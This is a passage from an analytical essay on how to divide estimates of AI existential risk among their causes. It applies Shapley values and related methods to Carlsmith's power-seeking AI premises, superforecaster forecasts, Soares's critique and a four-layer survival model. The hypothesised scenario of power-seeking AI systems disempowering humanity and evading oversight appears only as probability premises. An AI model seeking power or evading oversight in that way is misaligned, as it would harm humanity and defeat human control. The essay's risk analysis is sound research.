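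| Alignment difficulty | 16.7% | 30.9% |
| High-impact failures | 16.7% | 14.5% |
| Disempowerment | 16.7% | 30.9% |
| Catastrophe | 16.7% | 1.7% |

The logarithmic shares don't depend on which doubt we remove first, because making alignment difficulty certain, for example, always multiplies the estimate by 2.5. Merging disempowerment and catastrophe gives the merged premise 32.6%, the sum of the two old shares, and leaves the other four shares unchanged. We get similar shares without logarithms. If we measure the fall in percentage points and average over all the orders, alignment difficulty and disempowerment get 29.5% each, timelines and high-impact failures 15.3% each, incentives 8.3% and catastrophe 2.0%.

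But these are shares of the reasons for thinking we are safe, not shares of the risk. If Carlsmith became certain that alignment is difficult, his estimate would rise from 5.1% to 12.8%, while alignment difficulty's share would fall from 30.9% to zero. The 30.9% is how much of his reassurance comes from the chance that alignment is not so difficult, so it would be wrong to report it as the share of AI risk that comes from alignment difficulty.

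### Premises that assume earlier premises

A later premise in a chain like this makes sense only if the earlier ones hold. The disempowerment premise is about whether "this" power-seeking will scale up, which presupposes that some AI system has sought power. The 40% is therefore the probability of disempowerment only in a future where people have built these systems, the incentives were strong, alignment was hard and the damage has already passed a trillion dollars.

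This makes the logarithmic shares depend on the order in which Carlsmith wrote the premises. Suppose he had first asked whether power-seeking AI systems will disempower humanity by 2070, and only then whether anyone will be able to build such systems. If the systems do disempower humanity, someone must have been able to build them, so timelines would get nothing instead of 14.5%. Averaging over all the orders would remove this dependence, but it would need probabilities he never gave, such as the chance of strong incentives to build systems that may turn out to be impossible.

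It also means that an event in the world rarely changes only one premise. In an invented example, the first three premises hold, and AI developers are careless in half of the possible futures. In those futures, high-impact failures have a probability of 90%, and if they occur, they lead to disempowerment half the time. In the other half, developers are careful, and the two probabilities are 40% and 17.5%. Across both kinds of future, high-impact failures have a probability of 65%, and disempowerment has a probability of 40% once they occur. These are Carlsmith's figures, and they multiply to 26%.

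Suppose a treaty makes every developer careful. An analyst who lowers only the figure for high-impact failures, from 65% to 40%, gets a product of 16%. The correct answer is 7%, because the treaty also lowers the probability that a failure leads to disempowerment. Carelessness is a cause of the risk that affects two premises at once but isn't itself a premise.

### Dividing a disagreement between forecasters

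If two people give probabilities for the same premises, each person's numbers can serve as the reference level for the other's. The total to divide is then the gap between their estimates.

Suppose one forecaster gives two premises probabilities of 0.4 and 0.5, which multiply to 0.20, and another gives 0.2 and 0.4, which multiply to 0.08. The gap is 0.12. If we change the first premise from 0.4 to 0.2 before changing the second, the estimate falls by 0.10, from 0.20 to 0.10. If we change it after the second, the estimate falls by 0.08, from 0.16 to 0.08, so the average fall is 0.09. The same calculation for the second premise gives falls of 0.02 and 0.04, which average 0.03. The first premise therefore accounts for three-quarters of the gap.

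Unlike most risk tables, this one has no blanks, because every entry is a product of numbers that the forecasters have given.

We can do the same with Carlsmith and a group of superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. The forecasting company Good Judgment had them review his argument, and Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith's employer, paid for the project. The table uses the superforecasters' median probabilities from the final round in May 2023.

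| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters | Part of the gap, in percentage points | Logarithmic share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 80% | −0.49 | −6% |
| Incentives | 80% | 90% | −0.27 | −4% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 58% | −0.90 | −12% |
| High-impact failures | 65% | 25% | 1.80 | 30% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 5% | 3.13 | 65% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 1.66 | 27% |
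| Product or total | 5.14% | 0.21% | 4.93 | 100% |

The superforecasters gave the first three premises higher probabilities than Carlsmith did, so those rows are negative. They gave a 42% chance that all three hold, twice his 21%. Once high-impact failures are included, the estimates are close, at 10% for the superforecasters and 14% for Carlsmith. Nearly all of the disagreement is about what happens after a trillion dollars of damage, and disempowerment alone accounts for almost two-thirds of the gap by either measure.

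The average covers a wide range of effects, though. Changing the disempowerment probability moves the estimate by anything from 0.7 to 9.0 points, depending on which other numbers we have already switched, and the upper figure is almost twice the whole gap. The logarithmic share is the better summary here because it is 65% in every order.

About a quarter to a third of the gap comes from the catastrophe premise. Carlsmith thinks this premise is largely a matter of philosophy and ethics, so he is less inclined to defer to people whose skill is in forecasting events, which seems reasonable. If the superforecasters had used his 95%, their product would have been 0.5% instead of 0.2%, and his estimate would still have been about ten times theirs.

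Some of the disagreement may also be about what the premises mean. A reader who takes alignment difficulty to mean something fairly mild will give it a high probability, and will then expect fewer high-impact failures when it holds. The superforecasters' figures for those two premises, 58% and 25%, fit this pattern. Merging the premises combines the −12% and 30% into 18%. Carlsmith concedes that people who disagree about a premise may be interpreting it differently.

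When Good Judgment's forecasters estimated the overall probability that all six premises are true, their median was 1%, about five times the product of their medians for the individual premises. Each forecaster could still have been consistent. Suppose three people give two premises probabilities of 10% and 50%, 50% and 10%, and 10% and 10%. The median for each premise is 10%, so the product of the medians is 1%, but the median of the three people's own products is 5%. The table above divides a gap of 4.9 points, while the gap between the two stated conclusions is only about 4 points. A division based on the medians may not describe any one person's disagreement with Carlsmith.

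### Whether the premises leave out other routes

All of this treats the product of the premises as the risk. Carlsmith says the product is a lower bound, even for the kind of catastrophe he had in mind. Someone might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity despite weak incentives, or accidentally deploy a system that nobody found attractive. Systems that lack one of his three properties might also seek power. He would add perhaps a percentage point or two for such cases.

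The shares become unequal when there are extra routes to the outcome. Suppose that 5 points of risk need all six premises and one more point needs all of them except strong incentives. Incentives then get 13.9% of the 6 points, and each of the other premises gets 17.2%. As more routes are added, the shares depend more on how the world works and less on the number of premises, but someone has to estimate each route separately.

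The AI safety researcher Nate Soares thinks this style of argument makes the risk look much too small. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he points out that people who want to seem reasonably uncertain give each premise a probability near 50%. The product of n premises is then close to 1 in 2^n, or 12.5% for three premises and about 1.5% for six. Carlsmith's 5% is between these two figures. Soares calls this mistake the multi-stage fallacy. He also argues that if the first few premises come true, whatever made them true has probably made the later ones likely too, so the later probabilities should be much closer to 100%.

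His own probabilities for the three-premise version are 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. When he filled in the six-premise version before seeing the product, he got 69%, and he took the difference as a sign that he had committed the fallacy.

The gap between Soares's 77% and the 4.6% from Carlsmith's three premises is 72 points. Timelines account for 8 of these, alignment difficulty for 27, and the premise that misaligned systems disempower humanity for 37. The 8 points probably understate how much timelines matter to Soares. He said he would give humanity much better odds if advanced AI arrived after 2070, so his 95% figures for the other two premises likely include some of his views about timing.

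Soares wants forecasters to also reverse the argument by listing what humanity needs to survive. In his example, which uses probabilities that aren't his own, survival requires at least 20 years to prepare (50%), a fairly easy alignment problem (75%) and a competent research culture (60%). The chance of survival is then 22.5%. The logarithmic shares of this product are 46%, 19% and 34%, and they divide the reasons for thinking we are in danger. Whether the method gives shares of safety or shares of danger therefore depends on which outcome the forecaster writes as a product.

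Eli Lifland, a forecaster who also reviewed the report, had a similar worry. Carlsmith's premises lead a reader to ask how likely some particular set of systems is to take over, but Lifland would ask how likely the world is to reach a stable state in which nobody deploys a system capable of taking over. That state is harder to reach when many companies and governments can build such a system. He gave the six premises a joint probability of 30% and put the risk of any existential catastrophe involving AI at 35% to 40%.

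Carlsmith agreed that the world needs to reach a state where nobody deploys such systems, and that the report could have made this clearer. But he thought estimating the chance of a good future in general would bring in too much else, including deliberate misuse and catastrophes unrelated to AI.

His main reply to Soares was that some claims do depend on many conditions. If someone predicts that you will win the lottery and that lightning will then strike you while a shark eats you, it is right to multiply the probabilities. The skill is in choosing premises that show how many separate conditions a claim has, without adding more. He doubted that the routes his premises miss make up more than half of the risk. He also denied that humanity needs all three of Soares's conditions to survive, since it might, for example, survive with less than 20 years to prepare.

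Carlsmith's argument about method is stronger because, although splitting premises can invent false conditions, merging them can also hide real ones. But Soares is right about hidden common causes, and Carlsmith partly concedes this. He had been considering a higher probability for disempowerment, because worlds with a trillion dollars of damage may largely be the same worlds in which humanity loses control.

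### When every route to survival has to fail

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, build their estimate from the ways humanity might survive. They describe four layers of protection, and AI destroys humanity only if all four fail:

- Technical plateau: scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research that would make it so.
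- Alignment: extremely powerful systems have goals that prevent them from destroying humanity.
- Oversight: people can reliably detect and disable the systems that would.

The estimate covers the next few thousand years, not just the period to 2070. Near-extinction and a complete loss of human autonomy count as failures to survive. The estimate also includes misuse, because a technical plateau has to rule out systems that would let terrorists destroy humanity.

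Although the emphasis is on survival, the arithmetic has the same form as Carlsmith's. The probability of destruction is again a product, this time of four failure probabilities, so the Shapley value gives each failure a quarter of the risk.

The logarithmic shares are easier to interpret here than with Carlsmith's premises, because each share belongs to something that might save us. Cappelen and colleagues give several sets of illustrative probabilities, including one for an "alignment fan", who has the most faith in alignment and the second most in oversight.

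| Layer | Chance that it works if the earlier layers fail | Survival credited to it in order, in percentage points | Logarithmic share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | 10% | 10.0 | 7% |
| Cultural plateau | 20% | 18.0 | 15% |
| Alignment | 50% | 36.0 | 45% |
| Oversight | 40% | 14.4 | 33% |
| Total | | 78.4 | 100% |

The probability of destruction is 21.6%. Oversight gets a third of the safety by logarithms but only 18% of the 78.4 points in the third column, where it gets credit only for futures in which everything else has failed. Cappelen and colleagues compare this to two shipping companies that might each send a boat to rescue you from a desert island. If both boats come and you board the first company's, did the second company save you too? They argue that we needn't decide, since an estimate of survival requires only the chance that the second boat comes when the first doesn't.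 That is true for the total, but dividing the credit does require deciding, and the logarithmic and sequential shares are two ways of doing so.

Multiplying the layers also magnifies small disagreements about each one. An optimist who gives every layer a 90% chance of working puts the risk of destruction at one in 10,000, while a pessimist who gives every layer 10% puts it at 66%. The pessimist's risk is 6,561 times the optimist's. Cappelen and colleagues give this figure as the ratio between their chances of survival, but the optimist's chance of survival is only about three times the pessimist's.

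They conclude that the risk is probably at least 5%. If each of the four layers has a 50% chance of working, the probability of destruction is 6.25%, and they think the challenges facing each layer make it unreasonable to be much more optimistic. But 6.25% is one in 2^4, the figure Soares's rule gives for anyone who is unsure about four steps. Five layers at 50% would give about 3%, and three would give 12.5%. The example's support for a 5% threshold therefore depends on the number of layers, which the calculation takes from the taxonomy.

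## Whether the Shapley axioms suit causes of catastrophe

The Shapley value gives each of six premises a sixth of the risk, and each of four layers of protection a quarter, because it meets four conditions: exact addition, symmetry, additivity and the zero condition, under which a cause that never changes the risk gets nothing. Game theorists devised these conditions for dividing what people earn together. The causes of a catastrophe earn nothing and have no claims on each other, so it isn't obvious that the conditions should apply to them.

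### What the theorem proves and what it leaves open

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of methods for explaining machine-learning predictions, states that Shapley's theorem assumes a finite list of players and a number for every combination of them, with zero for the empty one.

Even if someone fills a risk table with wild guesses, the theorem still allows only one way to divide them that meets the conditions. Il Idrissi, Fernandes Machado and Charpentier (2025), in *Beyond Shapley Values*, point out that the conditions govern only how we combine the entries, so no rule can repair a badly chosen table. *Shapley Revisited* (2025) makes a similar point about measuring each database record's responsibility for the answer to a query. The meaning of the conditions there depends on how the researcher turns the query into a game. For AI risk, the analyst chooses the causes, their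 reference levels and any grouping before applying the theorem.

The risk table limits the shares even without the full set of conditions. Suppose we accept only that the shares add up, and that each interaction term is divided among the causes in it, in any proportions. In the invented AI example, misalignment (M) can then get anything from 3 to 8 points, misuse (U) 1 to 3 and competitive pressure (R) 0 to 6. Il Idrissi and colleagues call these divisions the Harsanyi set. Someone who knew every entry in the table exactly could defend those limits as facts about the risk, but would need the remaining conditions to narrow R's share from a range of 0 to 6 points to 2.83.

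### Exact addition and the mortar mixer

In *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (1974, reprinted in an epidemiology journal in 2006), the geneticist Richard Lewontin argues that some totals shouldn't be divided at all. If two men build a wall, we can measure their contributions by counting the bricks each man lays. But if one man prepares the mortar and the other lays the bricks, Lewontin thinks it absurd to compare the volume of mortar with the volume of bricks. He finds it even more absurd to say how many inches of a man's height come from his genes and how many from his environment. He concludes that when causes interact to produce an event, we can't assign a quantity to each, even in principle, and that we could do so only if the causes were completely independent.

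A risk covers many possible histories rather than a single event, so his objection applies to only part of it. In the AI example, the 4 points that misalignment and misuse produce separately can each be credited to one cause, as bricks can be credited to the man who laid them. The other 6 arise only in combination with competitive pressure, but the analyst has to divide them anyway to make the shares add up exactly to the total.

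*Apportioning causal responsibility* (Sober 2010, first published in 1988) describes a case where dividing makes sense. Physicists can ask whether a particle's acceleration is due more to gravity or to electricity, because one law gives the force from mass, another gives the force from charge, and they can compare the two. The nearest equivalents in the AI example are the risks from each cause alone, which are 3, 1 and 0. But the separate forces on a particle combine to give the whole force, whereas these three risks add up to only 4 of the 10 points. We have no further law for working out how much of the other 6 points competitive pressure supplied.

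The best argument for requiring the shares to add up exactly to the total is that someone may have to divide the whole amount. The bricklayer and the mortar mixer can agree to split their fee equally without believing that each built half the wall. An insurer charging AI companies for a joint risk is in the same position. Il Idrissi and colleagues also defend the requirement for explanations, where there is no money to divide, because it ties the shares to the quantity the analyst set out to explain.

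That second defence doesn't require a share for each cause. The seven interaction terms also add up to 10 points, and they assign joint risk to combinations of causes instead of splitting it among them. Exact addition is a problem only if each cause must also get one number, so an analyst who has no bill to divide can meet Lewontin's objection by dropping that requirement.

Lewontin similarly proposed that biologists study the norm of reaction, a table of the outcome for every combination of genes and environment. It is the biological counterpart of the risk table. For example, he plots the survival of fruit fly larvae with different chromosomes at three temperatures. Many of the lines cross, so a chromosome that does well at one temperature may do badly at another, and any single figure for the importance of genes would depend on which temperatures were common.

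He also anticipated the reply that interactions may be small enough to ignore, and warned that measurements over a narrow range of conditions usually underestimate the interaction over the whole range. Everything we know about AI incidents comes from years without a catastrophe, so even if competition and misalignment seemed to act separately in those incidents, they might interact in a catastrophe.

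### What a random order of removal would mean

Shorrocks reads a cause's share as the expected effect of removing it when the causes are removed in a random order, which offers a way around Lewontin's objection. Misalignment's 5.33 points would then be a real quantity, the average effect of removing it across the six possible orders. The problem with this reading is that nobody will actually choose the order at random.

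If the average over orders represents uncertainty about which problem humanity will solve first, we should weight each order by its probability, and there is no reason to expect these probabilities to be equal. Suppose there is a two-thirds chance that humanity will eliminate competitive pressure last of the three causes, because treaties are hard to negotiate. If the two orders that end with competitive pressure are equally likely, and so are the other four, the expected effects are 6.42 points for misalignment, 2.17 for misuse and 1.42 for competitive pressure. These also add up to 10 before rounding.

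Il Idrissi and colleagues note that giving every order the same probability maximises entropy, so it assumes the least about the order. That is a sensible starting point for someone who knows nothing about the order. But anyone who learned more about treaties would have to change the shares, even though the risk table stayed the same.

The lottery also always ends with every cause removed, but in reality some may never be. Suppose that when we remove one cause, each of the others has only a 10% chance of having been removed already, independently. The expected effects are then 7.4 points for misalignment, 2.7 for misuse and 5.3 for competitive pressure, which sum to 15.4. They would equal the Shapley values if that chance, instead of being 10%, were equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. That assumption is hard to justify for AI policy.

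In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) doubt that averaging over all possible contrasts is a sensible summary, because people who ask for an explanation care about some contrasts more than others. They borrow an example of beetles that grow long wings at certain temperatures if they have either of two mutations. Philosophers and psychologists find that people prefer to cite the temperature, because it is necessary for long wings and neither mutation is.

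For a beetle with both mutations, the Shapley value gives the temperature two-thirds of the credit and each mutation a sixth. People prefer this ranking, so the example is less damaging than Kumar and colleagues suggest. But the average doesn't show the reason for the ranking, which is that changing the temperature would always prevent the long wings, while removing one mutation never would.

### Causes that enter the table alike

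Symmetry is attractive in a subject as contested as AI risk. *Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (2026) describes it as a form of anonymity, because interchangeable players are treated the same whoever they are. An analyst can't give competitive pressure a larger share just because they dislike the AI race.

But people often have good reasons outside the table to treat two causes differently. Suppose a laboratory trains a dangerous model and guards it so well that it creates risk only if thieves copy it. Training and theft each add nothing alone but 6 points of risk together, so symmetry gives each 3. Yet the training came first and made the theft possible, and only the theft was a crime. A court and an engineer could agree on every entry in the table, but the court might assign nearly all the risk to the thieves, while the engineer, looking for the origin of the danger, might point to the training.

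Symmetry seems right to me when the shares only describe how the risk depends on each cause, because the two causes are interchangeable in that respect. It is much harder to defend when the shares are supposed to measure blame, which the axioms provide no way to include.

Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019) drop the symmetry axiom in *Asymmetric Shapley values* so that they can use causal knowledge. They work on machine-learning models, where the Shapley value divides a prediction among the model's inputs. They argue that if one input completely determines another, a user may want to give all the credit to the first. Their method keeps the other three conditions and lets the user give unequal weights to the orders in which inputs are added. One version allows only orders in which known causes come before their effects, and another allows only orders in which they come after. Both versions weight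 the allowed orders equally.

They tested the method on a neural network that predicts from census data whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. They required age, sex, race and native country to come before the other eight inputs, such as education and marital status. Sex had a fairly small Shapley value but the largest asymmetric one, about 3 percentage points of the network's 85% accuracy. That is substantial, since always guessing the more common answer would be right 76% of the time. Sex helps predict several of the later inputs, such as occupation and working hours, and the required order gives it credit for this.

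*shapr* (2025), which describes software for computing these values, explains that the user needs only a partial causal order, not a complete causal diagram, and can leave several inputs unordered relative to each other. This helps with loops. If competition makes misalignment worse and misaligned systems make competition worse, the user can put both in one group and average over the orders within it. If misuse is also part of the loop, all three causes belong in one group and the result is the ordinary Shapley value. A related method, causal Shapley values, also requires the user to say whether the members of each group share a hidden common cause, such as distrust between governments, which might increase both competition and misuse.

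Frye and colleagues' version for root causes would wrongly give competitive pressure no points if we applied it directly to the AI example, because it adds root causes first and a pure amplifier adds nothing when it comes first. Mason and Tu's rule for causal chains removes the root cause first and gives it 6 points. The difference comes from what the entries mean. When Frye and colleagues add sex as an input, the remaining inputs take values typical for people of that sex, but when we add competitive pressure to the risk table, misalignment and misuse stay at their reference levels, even if a race would normally increase both.

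| Removal orders allowed | M | U | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six | 5.33 | 1.83 | 2.83 |
| R before M | 3.00 | 1.67 | 5.33 |
| R before both M and U | 3.00 | 1.00 | 6.00 |
| R after both M and U | 7.50 | 2.50 | 0.00 |

(All figures are invented, in percentage points of risk.)

Kumar and colleagues consider it a significant limitation that asymmetric values are so sensitive to what the user claims to know. The table supports them, since assuming only that competitive pressure comes before misalignment nearly doubles its share. For census data, few people would dispute that age comes before education. The causal order of AI risks is much less certain, so people who disagreed about the shares would end up arguing about the order.

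### When another cause always suffices

The zero condition rightly stops us from attributing part of an AI catastrophe to something that made no difference, such as the colour of a company's logo. But *Null player neutrality in TU-games* (2026) notes that giving nothing to a player who contributes nothing may conflict with some ethical positions, and proposes a weaker condition. Under this condition, if we add to a game a second game in which a player makes no difference, that player's payoff may change, but the change can depend only on the second game's total and not on how the other players produce it.

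The Shapley value meets this weaker condition, but so do an equal split and any mixture of the two. If we added the logo's colour to the three causes in the AI example, a rule halfway between the Shapley value and an equal split would give it 1.25 points. A community might well share its income with members who can't work out of generosity, but generosity is no reason to assign risk to a logo's colour.

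The zero condition is harder to accept when a cause makes no difference only because something else would have had the same effect. Suppose a company's AI system creates 10 points of risk, and a state is certain to build an equivalent system that would cause the same catastrophes. The risk is 10 points whether one or both systems exist.

If the analyst lists both systems as causes, each gets 5 points. The zero condition doesn't apply to the company's system because it would make a difference without the state's. If the analyst instead treats the state's system as fixed background, the company's system makes no difference in any remaining combination, so it gets zero and all 10 points go to the remainder that no listed cause explains.

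The difference is still large if the state's system would produce only 9 of the same 10 points. The company then gets 5.5 points when both are on the list and 1 point when the state is in the background. A company that says "someone else would have built it anyway" is in effect asking for the state to be put in the background.

Zero is the right answer for a campaigner deciding whether to stop the company, since stopping it would prevent nothing. It looks wrong if the company's system kills everybody a week before the state's would have, because most people would say that the company caused the catastrophe. I don't think this is a good argument against the zero condition, which only assigns a share of zero to a cause that makes no difference. The mistake, if there is one, is to measure causation by what would happen without the cause. Every entry in a risk table relies on that test, so another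 rule for dividing the risk wouldn't help.

### Averaging over rival models

Additivity is the least intuitively appealing of the four conditions. Kumar and colleagues object that the sum of two games has little meaning, and they quote a game theory textbook in which Osborne and Rubinstein call the condition "mathematically convenient" and "not nearly so innocent as the other two".

Without additivity, the other three conditions allow a rule that gives nothing to irrelevant causes and splits the total equally among the rest. Suppose three companies create separate risks of 8, 1 and 1 points that don't interact. This rule assigns 3.33 points to each company. Additivity prevents this by requiring the rule to divide each risk separately and then add up each company's shares.

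Sums are also useful for risks. People who disagree about AI often have different models of how a catastrophe would happen, and each model implies its own risk table. If we average the tables entry by entry, weighting each table by the probability of its model, additivity (with the usual extension to weighted sums) guarantees that a cause's share in points is the weighted average of its shares under the models. Frye and colleagues mention the same advantage for predictions that combine several machine-learning models.

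Percentages don't behave this way. Suppose two equally likely models disagree about both the total risk and the importance of misalignment.

| | First model | Second model | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total risk, in points | 20 | 2 | 11 |
| Misalignment's share, in points | 18 | 0.2 | 9.1 |
| Misalignment's share, as a percentage | 90% | 10% | 50% |

(All figures are invented.)

Misalignment accounts for 9.1 of the 11 points of average risk, so its share of expected risk is 83%. The plain average of its percentages in the two models is 50%, because it counts both models equally even though the second contributes little of the risk. We can also get 83% by weighting each model's percentage by the probability of that model given that a catastrophe occurred. A catastrophe is ten times as likely under the first model as under the second, so the first model's probability would rise from one-half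 to ten-elevenths.

The gap remains even if the alarming model is unlikely. If the first model has a probability of 10% and the second 90%, the average risk is 3.8 points and misalignment accounts for 1.98 points, or 52%, but the average of the percentages is 18%. An organiser who asked a panel for percentages and averaged the answers could be seriously misled, even if every expert answered perfectly. Averaging the experts' shares in points would avoid this problem, but taking medians would not, because the median of the experts' shares can differ from the shares in a table of median risks.

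None of the conditions determines which scale to use for the outcome. Consider two independent hazards that would destroy humanity with probabilities of 90% and 50%. Together they give a 95% risk, which the Shapley value divides into 67.5 and 27.5 percentage points, or shares of 71% and 29%. Applying the same formula to the logarithm of the chance of survival gives shares of 77% and 23%. The hazards interact on the probability scale, because some histories contain both, but not on the logarithmic scale. Whether causes count as independent enough for Lewontin's exception can therefore depend on the scale.

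Economists have the same problem with inequality. Chantreuil and Trannoy say that anyone who divides a Gini index has to believe that its numerical value means something beyond how it ranks distributions. That belief is easier to defend for probabilities. Halving a 10% risk prevents half of the expected catastrophes, and the rule for averaging over models works because probabilities average that way too. These are good reasons to divide risk in percentage points, but they come from how we use probabilities, not from Shapley's theorem.

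### Young's alternative and a related one

In 1985, the economist H. Peyton Young derived the Shapley value without assuming additivity or the zero condition. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) takes the same approach. Besides exact addition and symmetry, Young's proof assumes only strong monotonicity, which means that if a cause always adds at least as much risk in one table as in another, its share must be at least as large in the first. This condition is close to Di Maso's "marginal rationality."

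The zero condition follows from the other axioms. If every entry in a table is zero, exact addition and symmetry give every cause a share of zero. A cause that never changes the risk in another table adds nothing in either table, so strong monotonicity requires its share to be the same in both. Its share in the second table is therefore also zero.

This is a better foundation for tracking risks over time. If misalignment became more dangerous in every combination of causes, a regulator would expect misalignment's share to rise, or at least not fall. The alternative rule that Kumar and colleagues describe fails this test. If the company with 8 points of separate risk cut it to 5, the other two companies' shares would fall from 3.33 to 2.33 points each, although neither had changed anything.

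Strong monotonicity holds only for shares measured in points, not for percentages of the total. Suppose misalignment and misuse cause separate risks of 3 and 1 points, and these rise to 4 and 8. Misalignment has become more dangerous, but its share of the total has fallen from 75% to 33%. A headline that reported only the percentages would suggest that misalignment risk was shrinking.

*ESENSC* (2026) reviews another set of conditions that leads to the Shapley value. It keeps exact addition and the zero condition and includes a third, differential marginality. Under this condition, if the difference between what two causes add is the same in two tables, the gap between their shares must also be the same. In the AI example, when each cause is added without the other, misalignment adds 3 points more than competitive pressure if misuse is absent and 2 points more if it is present. The gap between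 their Shapley shares is the average, 2.5 points.

The entries for worlds with both causes don't affect that gap. If two experts put the total risk at 10 and 40 points but agree about the worlds that contain only one of the two causes, the gap must be 2.5 points for both experts. This is another form of the equal split of joint risk. *ESENSC* notes that symmetry and additivity together imply differential marginality, so differential marginality adds no requirement to Shapley's conditions.

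Young's version answers the complaint that additivity is merely convenient, because his three conditions imply it. But it still requires symmetry and shares that sum exactly to the total, so Lewontin's mortar mixer and the theft of the guarded model are as troublesome for Young's conditions as for Shapley's.

### What the machine-learning critics add

Part of the dispute in machine learning concerns inputs that a model ignores but that help predict the inputs it uses. Kumar and colleagues describe a dilemma. If the table records what we would predict after learning some of the inputs, an ignored input can get a share. If it records what the model would do if we changed some of the inputs, ignored inputs get nothing, but the model has to make predictions for combinations it has never seen, such as Frye and colleagues' example of a person listed as both "never married" and "husband".

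Il Idrissi and colleagues work out a case of the first kind. A model adds two independent inputs and ignores a third that is correlated with the first. If the correlation is 0.8, the Shapley value attributes 34% of the variation in the model's output to the first input, 50% to the second and 16% to the ignored input. The zero condition doesn't prevent this, because learning the third input's value changes the prediction. A different rule, which they call proportional marginal effects, gives 50%, 50% and 0%.

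For causes of catastrophe, the first half of the dilemma is easy to settle. A risk table should record what happens when we remove a cause, so a symptom gets no share of the risk. For example, if worried governments held more AI summits as the danger grew, the number of summits would predict catastrophe without causing it. The second half is more serious because nearly all the table's entries describe worlds that nobody has seen.

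Some of those worlds may be impossible. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) argues that game theory allows every combination of players, whereas an explanation should leave some out. The theft of a model that nobody trained is one such combination. If we exclude that world, training must come before theft in any order we add the causes, so theft gets all 6 points and training gets none. This settles the split but credits only the last step, which an engineer looking for the origin of the danger would reject.

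*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) makes a different objection, that Shapley values can give a positive share to irrelevant inputs and zero to relevant ones. Roughly, an input is relevant if it belongs to a minimal set of inputs that guarantees the prediction. Suppose misalignment alone made a catastrophe certain, and misuse alone made it 50% likely. Misuse would be irrelevant in this sense, because the only minimal set that guarantees catastrophe is misalignment by itself. The Shapley value would still give misuse 25 of the 100 percentage points. That seems reasonable for a risk, since misuse would make catastrophe 50% likely if we solved misalignment. The objection matters more for explaining a single decision by a machine than for dividing a probability.

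Kumar and colleagues conclude that the Shapley value is ill-suited as a general measure of importance. Il Idrissi and colleagues would keep the game theory but rely much less on Shapley's conditions. They would first choose the quantity to explain, then the entries in the table, and then a rule for dividing the total. The rule could vary with the purpose. Their advice fits AI risk well, because people who disagree about the entries are at least disagreeing about what the world is like.

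The mathematics may also make people trust the shares too much. Kumar and colleagues cite a study by Kaur and others in which many data scientists misunderstood what a Shapley analysis showed but still used it to decide whether a model was ready for use. In another study they cite, managers judged a model useful because its list of important inputs matched their intuitions, and a data scientist defended the surprising inputs by saying that models use "a lot of complex math". A data scientist can at least test a model's predictions on new cases, but nobody can test a table of risks for worlds that don't exist.

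## Shares of risk and the effects of feasible interventions

AI safety funders are the readers most likely to act on a table of shares. If they divided their money in proportion to the shares in the invented AI example, 53% would go to misalignment (M), 28% to competitive pressure (R) and 18% to misuse (U). Much of that money could do more good elsewhere. Few projects remove a cause completely, so funders need to know how much of a cause a project would remove for its cost, and how much that reduction would change total risk from its present level. This change in total risk is the project's marginal effect. Shapley values ignore cost, and they measure the fall in risk mostly from starting points other than the present.

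### The slope of the risk

A risk table covers only causes that are fully present or removed, so it has no entry for a 5% cut in competitive pressure. Owen (1972), in *Multilinear Extensions of Games*, filled in the values between entries with a function that matches every entry and is linear in each variable. (This is the same Guillermo Owen, but the function doesn't involve grouping.) Liu, Parilina and Zhao (2026), in *Leverage-Enhanced Sampling Owen Method for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, read each variable as the probability that a player takes part. For AI risk, each variable is the probability that a cause is present, independently of the others, and the function gives the expected risk.

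*Energy-Based Learning for Cooperative Games* (2021) writes the function in terms of interaction terms. We multiply each term by the probabilities of the causes in it and add up the results. If m, u and r are the probabilities that M, U and R are present, then:

expected risk = 3m + u + 4mr + ur + mur

This gives 10 points when all three probabilities are 1, and 7 when u is 0 and the other two are 1, as in the risk table.

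The slope for misalignment, the rate at which expected risk rises with m, is 3 + 4r + ur. If the probabilities all equal t, the slope is 3 + 4t + t². Owen showed that the Shapley value is the average of this slope as t rises from 0 to 1. Over that range, 4t averages 2 and t² averages 1/3, so misalignment's share is 3 + 2 + 1/3 = 5.33 points.

| Cause | Slope when every probability is t | At t = 0 | Average (Shapley value) | At t = 1 |
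|---|---|---|---|---|
| M | 3 + 4t + t² | 3 | 5.33 | 8 |
| U | 1 + t + t² | 1 | 1.83 | 3 |
| R | 5t + t² | 0 | 2.83 | 6 |

(All figures are invented, in percentage points of risk.)

At t = 0, the slope is the risk the cause adds by itself. At t = 1, it is the risk the cause adds when all the others are present, so the last column contains the falls in risk used to calculate the attributable fractions of 80%, 30% and 60%. The Banzhaf value is the slope at t = 1/2, where each of the other causes is as likely to be present as absent.

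The example's actual world is at t = 1, because all three causes are fully present. The slope for a project that slightly reduces misalignment today is therefore 8. The Shapley value averages that slope with the slopes in worlds where every cause is weaker to the same degree, but no project will start from those worlds.

### Three projects at the same price

Suppose three projects cost the same. One would reduce misalignment by 1%, another misuse by 8%, and the third competitive pressure by 5%. Multiplying each reduction by the slope at t = 1 gives the fall in risk.

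| Project | Reduction in the cause | Slope today | Fall in risk | Shapley value of the cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M | 1% | 8 | 0.08 | 5.33 |
| U | 8% | 3 | 0.24 | 1.83 |
| R | 5% | 6 | 0.30 | 2.83 |

(All figures are invented. Slopes, falls and Shapley values are in percentage points of risk.)

The best project is the one on competitive pressure, followed by misuse and then misalignment. Misalignment has the largest share of the risk, followed by competitive pressure and then misuse. It also has the steepest slope, but its project ranks last because the money buys so little progress on it.

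Cost explains most of the reversal but not all of the error. If each project reduced its cause by the same percentage, the one on competitive pressure would be three-quarters as good as the one on misalignment, since their slopes are 6 and 8, but the shares would make it look only about half as good. Averaging lowers the share of an amplifier like competitive pressure here, because it includes worlds where there is little to amplify.

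The slopes also change as projects succeed. The next table gives the value of each project after someone has completely removed one of the causes.

| Situation | M project | U project | R project |
|---|---|---|---|
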